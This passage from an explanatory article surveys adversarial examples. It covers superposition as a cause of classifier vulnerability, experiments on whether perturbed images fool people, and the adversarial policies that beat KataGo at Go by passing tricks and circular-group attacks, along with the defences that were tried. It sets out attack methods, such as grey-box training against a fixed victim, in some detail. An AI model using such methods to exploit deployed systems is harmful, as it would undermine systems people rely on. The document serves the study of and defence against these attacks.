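The term ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ is the overlap between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

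On ordinary inputs the interference is small because few features are present at once. Suppose 25 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. If an ordinary photograph contains two of them, each at strength 0.2, they add 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the target's measurement. The network can learn to remove this error by subtracting a fixed amount, perhaps 0.1, from every measurement. An attacker who raises all 25 features by 0.2 adds 25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The subtraction leaves 0.4, which the next layer processes as if the target feature were present. If the 25 changes had random signs, they would typically change the measurement by only about 0.1.

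The arithmetic is the same as for the panda, except that the small terms now come from features instead of pixels. This also suggests that perturbations look like static to people because the attacker is nudging many features whose only connection to the target is that they overlap with it. Researchers studying human perception later examined whether perturbations also contain something people can recognise. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the errors can build up, because each layer passes its false features to the next, where the attacker can use them in the same way.

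### Tests in small networks

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so researchers first test this explanation in toy models where they choose the features themselves. Gorton and Lewis extended a 2022 experiment by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Features can overlap more when they are usually absent, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack.

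They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But the total amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, and the arrangement of the feature directions apparently matters too. Vulnerability dropped when the features were stored in opposite pairs, and many adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

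Stevinson and colleagues studied the arrangement directly. In their task, every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. This lets them recompute the correct answer after an attack, so they never have to assume that a small change leaves it the same. The network compresses the input into m numbers and then computes a score for each of k classes. To push an input from class s to class t, the best perturbation of a given total size is

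$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where wₛ and wₜ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes, and W_e is the matrix that compresses the input. The formula says to change each input number according to how much its own direction lines up with the move from s to t.

Suppose three classes are represented by directions in a plane, with class 1 pointing east and class 2 pointing north. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the input north-west. This does not change the evidence for class 3 if class 3 points north-east, but it sharply reduces that evidence if class 3 points south-east, even though class 3 is not involved in the intended error.

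PGD found almost exactly these perturbations without being given the formula. The cosine similarity between its attacks and the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. With 2 dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for 2 classes to 11.1% for 8. When the network had a dimension for every class, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

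Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's directions together does not change how they overlap, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. When the input numbers were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together in the data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

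### Tests in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores for all the other classes, and compared these predictions with the actual changes. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They excluded the source and target classes because any successful attack must move those two scores in the predicted direction.

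The table gives their results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255. "Corrupted images" are photographs with ordinary damage such as blur or noise.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
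| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlations fit the theory, because the overlaps between classes predict what an attack does better when the classes have to overlap more. A similar pattern appeared in networks without a narrow layer when weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, made them use fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions in use fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

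The last column is a problem for any claim that overlap between classes is the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a side effect of a weaker network, because widening the network improves accuracy on corrupted images but hardly improves accuracy under attack. Their argument is reasonable, but the result also means that giving every class its own dimension barely helped. The attacks made about 85% of the widest network's correct answers wrong, compared with about 80% for the narrowest. Earlier layers may still contain much superposition, which this experiment did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues say their results show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

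Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study the inner layers of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions chosen from a large list. Gorton and Lewis expected more superposition to make this rebuilding harder. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD images also activated many more of the autoencoder's features in the last block of layers, about 351 on average compared with 126 for normal images. One-step attacks raised the average only to 128.

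In their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues accept the toy results but doubt that these measurements settle much about real networks. An autoencoder's error measures superposition only indirectly, and nobody has ruled out other reasons for the error to fall. The reviewers also cite a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently and found that the count can rise as a network becomes more robust. Whether it rose seemed to depend on how hard the task was for a network of that size. Shi and colleagues also note that the vision transformer correlations concern only the final class directions, not features recovered from earlier layers.

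Another problem with the evidence from adversarial training is that the training could reduce superposition as a by-product. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it makes a network drop faint patterns, which would leave fewer features to store. We would therefore expect the ResNet18 result whether superposition causes the vulnerability or merely falls along with it.

### Whether both explanations can hold

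Both explanations can be true, because they address different parts of the process. Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns a network learns from the data, while superposition describes how the network stores them. Each also seems sufficient by itself to make a simple model vulnerable. The cat-and-dog classifier above has a separate dimension for each of its two measurements, so it has no superposition, yet its accuracy still falls to 9%. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the attacks work only when the network has too few dimensions, so the data alone do not make it vulnerable.

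The explanations conflict if either is meant to be the main cause in real networks. Gorton and Lewis treat it as a serious possibility that superposition is the main cause, and they reinterpret the relabelling experiment to fit. In their view, a perturbation that pushes an image towards "frog" activates a mixture of overlapping features, each of which is useful elsewhere in the network, and the new network learns from these features. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition complements the other explanations. They suggest that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label.

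Much of the familiar evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Both predict that attacks transfer between similar networks and that making a network more robust lowers its accuracy, either because it gives up useful patterns or because it can store fewer features. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks also fit both, since they could exploit feature overlaps specific to one network.

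A better test would vary the data and the overlap separately. Varying the overlap while keeping the data fixed looks possible with existing tools. Researchers could train networks with progressively narrower layers on the filtered images that Ilyas and colleagues made, which contain mainly robust features. If the networks became easy to attack again without losing accuracy on ordinary images, overlap would be a cause of vulnerability even when the fragile patterns are mostly gone.

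The other half would keep the original photographs and train a network that stores the same features without overlap. If it resisted attacks, superposition would be the main cause. If small perturbations still fooled it, and a new network could still learn from those perturbations, the useful patterns would be enough to explain the failure. This half is much harder, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network. Making the network wider wouldn't solve this, since it may use the extra room to store more features.

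## Whether the same images fool people

People who describe adversarial examples often add that no human would make the same mistake, but nobody had tested this thoroughly when Elsayed and colleagues took up the question in 2018.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test can't treat people's answers as the correct labels, because then people could never be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues therefore took the correct label from the original photograph and kept the perturbation small enough that a person with plenty of time would still agree with it. This standard only works for testing people in a hurry, because if people with plenty of time also change their answer, they may have made a mistake or the picture may now really show something else.

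The person and the network also need comparable viewing conditions. A typical classifier processes the whole image once, equally sharply everywhere. A person sees fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, but can look around the picture. The visual cortex also has many more feedback connections than forward ones. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so the attacker has to build the image using networks and hope that it also fools people. The right comparison is therefore with a network whose weights the attacker hasn't seen.

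### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed each image to fool ten networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They gave each network an initial layer that blurs the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations were large enough to see (ε = 32 on a scale of 0 to 255). Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

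Any visible noise can make a brief image harder to recognise, so the participants also saw photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. This keeps the amount of noise the same but makes the attack ineffective. The flipped versions changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and estimates the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

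In another part of the experiment, both available answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the attacker's label more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain this, so the perturbation must have contained something dog-like that people could detect.

People generally named the altered images correctly when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may correct initial mistakes. They also say that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable to other attacks, which can't be found using ordinary networks.

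Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, complain that others often cite this experiment as proof that humans have adversarial examples. The participants classified only about 75% of images correctly to begin with, and they chose only between related classes, such as cats and dogs. Those conditions are sensible for measuring a small effect but very different from ordinary seeing.

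### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a machine labels images that fool it. They used 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that AlexNet labels as familiar objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and a random one from the other patterns, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time. When another group chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them did better than chance. When the question was simply "What is this?", 90% did better than chance.

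These last two figures measure how many people agreed with AlexNet more often than chance, not how often each person agreed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a random guesser would match AlexNet on one image out of 48, so anyone who matched it on two counted as agreeing with it. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. The average participant matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on even half.

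Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people were just matching colours and simple shapes. AlexNet labels one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". They offered people that label along with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all include an orange curve. Over ten patterns with alternatives like these, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time.

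People can also predict a machine's mistake without making it themselves. Someone can guess that a machine would call a round golden blob a bagel even if the blob doesn't look like a bagel to them.

### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues measured much smaller effects by showing people two altered copies of the same photograph, which stayed on the screen until the person chose one. In one experiment, with 389 participants, both copies could show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which copy looked more like a cat in some trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the noisier copy.

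With ε = 2, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is tiny, but with this many participants it is very unlikely to be chance, and it grew as ε rose to 16. Two similar experiments with about 390 people each also found a bias towards the attacker's label.

Participants still made few errors when they had to classify single images, even at ε = 16. They found perturbations from self-attention networks (the type used in vision transformers) more convincing than those from convolutional networks, the older standard design. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, which people also rely on.

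### A ceiling on robustness

The best evidence that unhurried people misread adversarial images comes from a project that set out to improve a leaderboard score. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the CIFAR-10 robustness problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the resulting loss to a formula, which for perfectly realistic synthetic images is

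$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, which they estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. A version that also accounts for image quality gave good predictions for two datasets they had left out of the fit.

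According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A model less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation, did one percentage point better. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 record given earlier.

In the long term, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the record model, so the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data.

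To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the original versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images "invalid" because the original label no longer fitted. The raters were three people and GPT-4. An image counted as valid if one person gave the original label with high confidence, or if any two of the four raters gave it. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, and the rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

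These results need some caution because there were only three raters, all from the same team, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. The raters' scores imply that they also misread more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack. But small pictures alone can't easily explain a drop this large. The results also raise the problem of the true label again. One of the images began as a photograph of a horse, and people no longer see a horse in it. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is wrong to keep the old label, but one could equally say that the attack fooled the people.

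Whether an image fools people probably depends partly on which network was used to make it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made using robust networks fool people more easily than images made using ordinary ones, even when people have extra time. This makes sense if adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, because the attacker then has to change something that people can also see.

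### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos think that humans have no adversarial examples in the strict sense. With a tiny change to almost any photograph, an attacker can make a standard network give it almost any wrong label. In their example, ResNet-50 labels a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after each colour value is changed by at most 1% of its range. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change within that limit could make a person see a crocodile. People recognise objects mainly by shape, and a change this small can't alter a shape much.

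This excludes much of what people call adversarial. A visual illusion works only for a particular arrangement of lines, and a drawing that could be a duck or a rabbit was ambiguous from the start. The experiment in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) falls outside the definition for the same reason. In it, 246 people gave more than 116,000 readings of images that a program had generated to look like ambiguous digits. The researchers used the answers to build a collection of digits that people disagreed about.

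The conjecture is unusually easy to test. Wichmann and Geirhos would accept an experiment that keeps the same 1% limit and has people look directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, then choose between "banana" and "crocodile". They don't say how many people would have to choose "crocodile", but a clear majority would surely count.

No experiment so far has come close to refuting the conjecture. The ε = 2 perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used are within the limit, but they only biased people's choices between two copies of an image. The images that Bartoldson and colleagues studied did change people's answers, but the images were tiny and the perturbations, at ε = 8/255, were about three times the limit. The conjecture looks right for any attack that researchers can build today. It is less certain for the best possible attack, because nobody has been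 able to search a human brain for failures the way researchers search a network.

### Shapes hidden in the perturbations

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found that perturbations that look like static partly consist of recognizable shapes hidden by noise. People, who rely on shape, may therefore use some of the same information as networks. The researchers took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and attacked each one on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Averaging preserves the patterns that the networks share and mostly cancels those specific to one network. If the noise from each network is independent, averaging over 270 networks makes it about 16 times weaker.

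The averaged perturbations showed recognisable outlines, such as a shark or a frog. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast stretched, picked the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. In untargeted attacks, the outline is a kind of negative of the object, so adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. Targeted attacks more often add parts of an object from the target class.

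The outlines also account for much of the attack's effect. Menn and colleagues reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2% with a change of 2% per colour value. The part of the perturbation inside the object's outline was enough to reduce accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while the background part left it above 60%.

This shows that attacks that work across many networks often target the parts of an object that a person would look at. It doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, because the participants looked at the perturbation by itself.

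### Robust networks still see differently

Attacks on robust networks affect people more, which suggests that these networks might categorize images roughly as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each of the 1,008 pictures got ten answers.

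Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The first result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the two always gave opposite answers, so their average agreement with people had to be about 50%. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while one person agreed with another 81.3% of the time. Robustness to small changes evidently brings a network only part of the way to human judgement.

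Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by changing a picture as much as possible while the target network still labelled it correctly. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures looked like coloured noise, but the target classified all of them correctly with almost complete confidence. A second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people also found a large gap between people and the target, though five people are too few to measure it well. On ImageNet photographs, a second network correctly labelled only 10% of the altered images, and none when the changes were larger.

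Whether people and machines differ in degree or in kind therefore depends on the perturbation. People respond to some attacks that work on many networks or on robust ones, though usually much less than the networks do, so the difference there is one of degree. Other attacks, such as Borji's ImageNet images or those Nakkiran designed not to transfer, exploit something peculiar to one network. Even other networks mostly don't respond to these, and no experiment has found that people do, so the evidence points to a difference in kind.

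## A Go program that beats professionals and loses to a weak opponent

An attacker in a board game can influence its opponent only by making legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won nearly all its games against KataGo, yet it plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

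### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19, and each tries to control more of the board. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) gives the rules for capture. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

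KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Its creator, David Wu, describes how they work together in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network takes a position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. The search plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the positions that follow, and continues along the lines that look best. Each new position it examines is roughly one search step, or "visit". KataGo learns by self-play. It uses the search to play games against itself, and the network then learns to predict the search's moves and the winner. The better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

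Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 search steps per move it is much stronger than the best humans. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a head start of two stones on the board. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin was not confident that he could win consistently even with that advantage.

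In practice, KataGo's training opponent is always KataGo itself, which rarely tries a plan that its own network rates as bad. Self-play still gave some reason to expect such a program to be hard to exploit. It resembles adversarial training for images, because KataGo always trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it, and an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

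### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute its gradients. They call this grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has it. They started from KataGo's own training method and made four main changes:

1. The attacker plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, so any weakness it finds will still be there in the next game.
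2. It learns only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would play as it would. The attacker can instead discover that a strange move works because KataGo answers it badly.
4. It faces successively stronger versions of KataGo. An attacker with random weights would lose almost every game against the finished program. KataGo's developers publish saved networks from the whole of its training, so the attacker starts against an early one and moves to a harder opponent each time its win rate passes a threshold. Later in training, the opponent also gets more search.

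The attacker can learn something even from games it loses, because its network also has to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end.

Wang and colleagues measured how much computation the attacker used as well as its win rate. With unlimited computation, an attacker could win by training a better Go player than KataGo, which would not reveal any particular weakness.

### The passing trick

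The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 data-centre chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. Human players would normally agree that these stray stones are dead and count the area for KataGo. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computers, stones stay on the board until someone captures them, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody. KataGo passes without capturing the stray stones, the attacker passes too, and the attacker wins on points. KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing was a real mistake.

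A little search makes the attack much less effective. When KataGo used eight search steps per move, the attacker won 15% of games, but a slower version of the attacker that also simulated KataGo's search won 88%.

Wang and colleagues then fixed the problem with a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was otherwise about as strong as before.

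### The circular attack

They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. It also won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version at that setting, so the patch had not created the weakness.

KataGo improved only slowly with more search. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when the unpatched program used a million steps per move, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. With so few games, the true rate at 10 million could be from about 58% to 84%, but even at 58% KataGo would lose most of its games. Searching 10 million steps takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

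This attacker took much more computation to train, at 2,223 GPU days. Wang and colleagues put that at 14% of the computation used for KataGo, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put it at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

In a typical game, the attacker gets a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with a closed loop of stones, and the attacker then fills the loop's liberties one by one. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside it, which Tseng and colleagues describe as trivial for an amateur. Instead it plays elsewhere as though the loop were safe. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the whole loop, when the game is already lost.

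### Amateurs beat the attacker, and experts copy it

The amateurs' wins show that the attacker is not better at Go than KataGo in general. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's rating measures only its average performance against ordinary opponents. The attacker doesn't seem to depend on reading far ahead, because giving it more than 600 search steps per move did not help and may have made it slightly worse.

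Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned to use the strategy without a computer by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, an online Go server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. By comparison, the world's best player, using ordinary play against a newer KataGo, needed a two-stone handicap in his own favour to win a match.

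The weakness is therefore a general pattern that a person can understand and use in new positions, without memorising a sequence of moves or calculating KataGo's exact replies. Once someone has found the pattern, other attackers don't need access to the network. The KGS bot had no connection to the researchers, and other players later beat several other leading programs in the same way. A poster in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a report that an amateur ranked 5 kyu, well below expert level, also succeeded.

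Human players transferred the attack to other Go programs better than the trained program did. Without further training, the program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both stronger than any human. It was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine could adjust, and beat Leela Zero even when Leela Zero used 100,000 search steps per move.

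### Three defences

Go should be a favourable place to build a robust AI system. The attacker has few legal moves, the program is already far stronger than people, and the known weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against two standards: the program should not make losing blunders that an ordinary player would avoid, and training an attacker that reliably beats it should take a lot of compute.

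The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues, including one that Wang and colleagues obtained earlier. The last column shows the attacker's total training computation as a share of the target's.

| Defence | Attack | Target's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, May 2023 network | Circular | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
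| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift (explained below) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Circular | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Circular | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Circular | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Circular | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
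| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

To defend against the circular attack, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which such an attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 steps per move, using a slightly different circular attack.

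Tseng and colleagues then trained another circular attacker that beat the December 2023 network. Wu added positions from that attacker's games to KataGo's training, but a new circular attacker beat the May 2024 network. The win rates against the May 2024 network are higher, but this doesn't show that KataGo had become less robust, because the attackers were different.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a loop. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one stone back. Go forbids repeating an earlier board position, so KataGo can't retake the stone, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo with 512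 search steps per move, but deeper search was more effective against it than against the circular attacks.

To train KataGo against a wider range of attacks, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they first trained KataGo on games in which it played the latest attacker 18% of the time and itself the rest. When KataGo stopped improving against that attacker, they trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. GPT-Red later used a similar arrangement for language models.

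Each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games when it could search, and it still beat the older attackers. The last version lost only a few percent of its games to all the earlier attackers. But the last round's attacker, which trained for longer than the others, beat it in 59% of games when it used 4,096 search steps per move and in 42% when it used 65,536.

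A separate attacker gave a better test of whether the defence worked against new attacks. Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original attacker and trained it only against the final KataGo, using about 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. The new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move but only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds gave some protection when KataGo searched more deeply. The original, undefended KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games at 4,096 steps per move, so the rounds also weakened its ordinary play somewhat.

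Finding attacks in these rounds took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo can learn to stop any fixed attack with little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually stop them all. Building that collection would require faster ways to find varied attacks.

The Go programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues instead built a program around a vision transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from points anywhere on the board. With 32,768 search steps per move, it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

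The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer. It also did badly against other convolutional programs it had not trained on, so the low win rate doesn't show that the new architecture protected the transformer. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 steps per move. The table lists the attacker's training compute as 467% of the transformer's because the transformer had only 563 GPU days of training and the attacker's total includes 2,223 GPU days for the original attack. The further training took about 409 GPU days.

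This test shows that a loop can fool a transformer too, but the program was smaller and had far less training than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or another architecture might solve the problem.

Almost all the successful attacks in these tests were variations on the circular attack. The loops differed in size and position, and especially in the shape of the small group inside. These differences barely matter to a person, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against every variation virtually 100% of the time. KataGo, however, had to learn many of the variations separately.

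### Why a loop might confuse the network

Wu proposed an explanation in an online discussion of the first results. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information from a point to its immediate neighbours, so it crosses the board one step at a time. Wu suggests that KataGo's network learned to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. At each stone, the network would take the total from the neighbour on one side, add any liberties of that stone, and pass the result to the neighbour on the other side.

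Suppose three stones in a line of 20 have one liberty each and the rest have none. A running total that starts at one end correctly reaches 3 at the other end and stops there. The method also works for a group with branches, as long as no branches join to form a loop.

Now suppose the 20 stones form a ring. After 20 steps, the total has gone once around and equals 3. But nothing tells the network to stop, so after 40 steps the total is 6, and it keeps growing with every circuit. The network would then treat a group that is about to die as though it had plenty of liberties. (The numbers are made up, and the real network may do something less tidy.)

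To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and ordinary training rarely rewards it. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large loop that is not already safe for some other reason. Small loops cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers are enough to process them. In the discussion, Wu was more than 70% confident that local processing and the rarity of examples were the main reasons for the failure.

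The best evidence for this comes from editing positions. When Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. This also answers a commenter's objection that KataGo solves other problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside. Those problems have no large loop, so the simple method should work on them.

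Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand, and all three badly misevaluated circular groups. They are separate programs trained in a similar way, so the error is unlikely to be specific to KataGo's training. After KataGo began training on a few more circular groups, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months, which supports the claim that it had trained on too few of them.

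Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the loop in one and broke it in the other. The activity was fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (separate maps of activity across the board) differed strongly. Adversarial training changed the same channels in a similar way. These channels therefore seem to be involved in the failure, but the comparison doesn't show that they count liberties.

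The main difficulty for the explanation is that the transformer also misjudges loops, even on boards as small as 11 × 11, though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. KataGo's network isn't purely local either, because Wu gave it a way to combine information from the whole board within one layer. Local processing may still make the wrong method easier to learn, but it can't be a necessary cause. The shortage of examples applies to both architectures, since both programs learned from self-play. Tseng and colleagues also think self-play is the likely common cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

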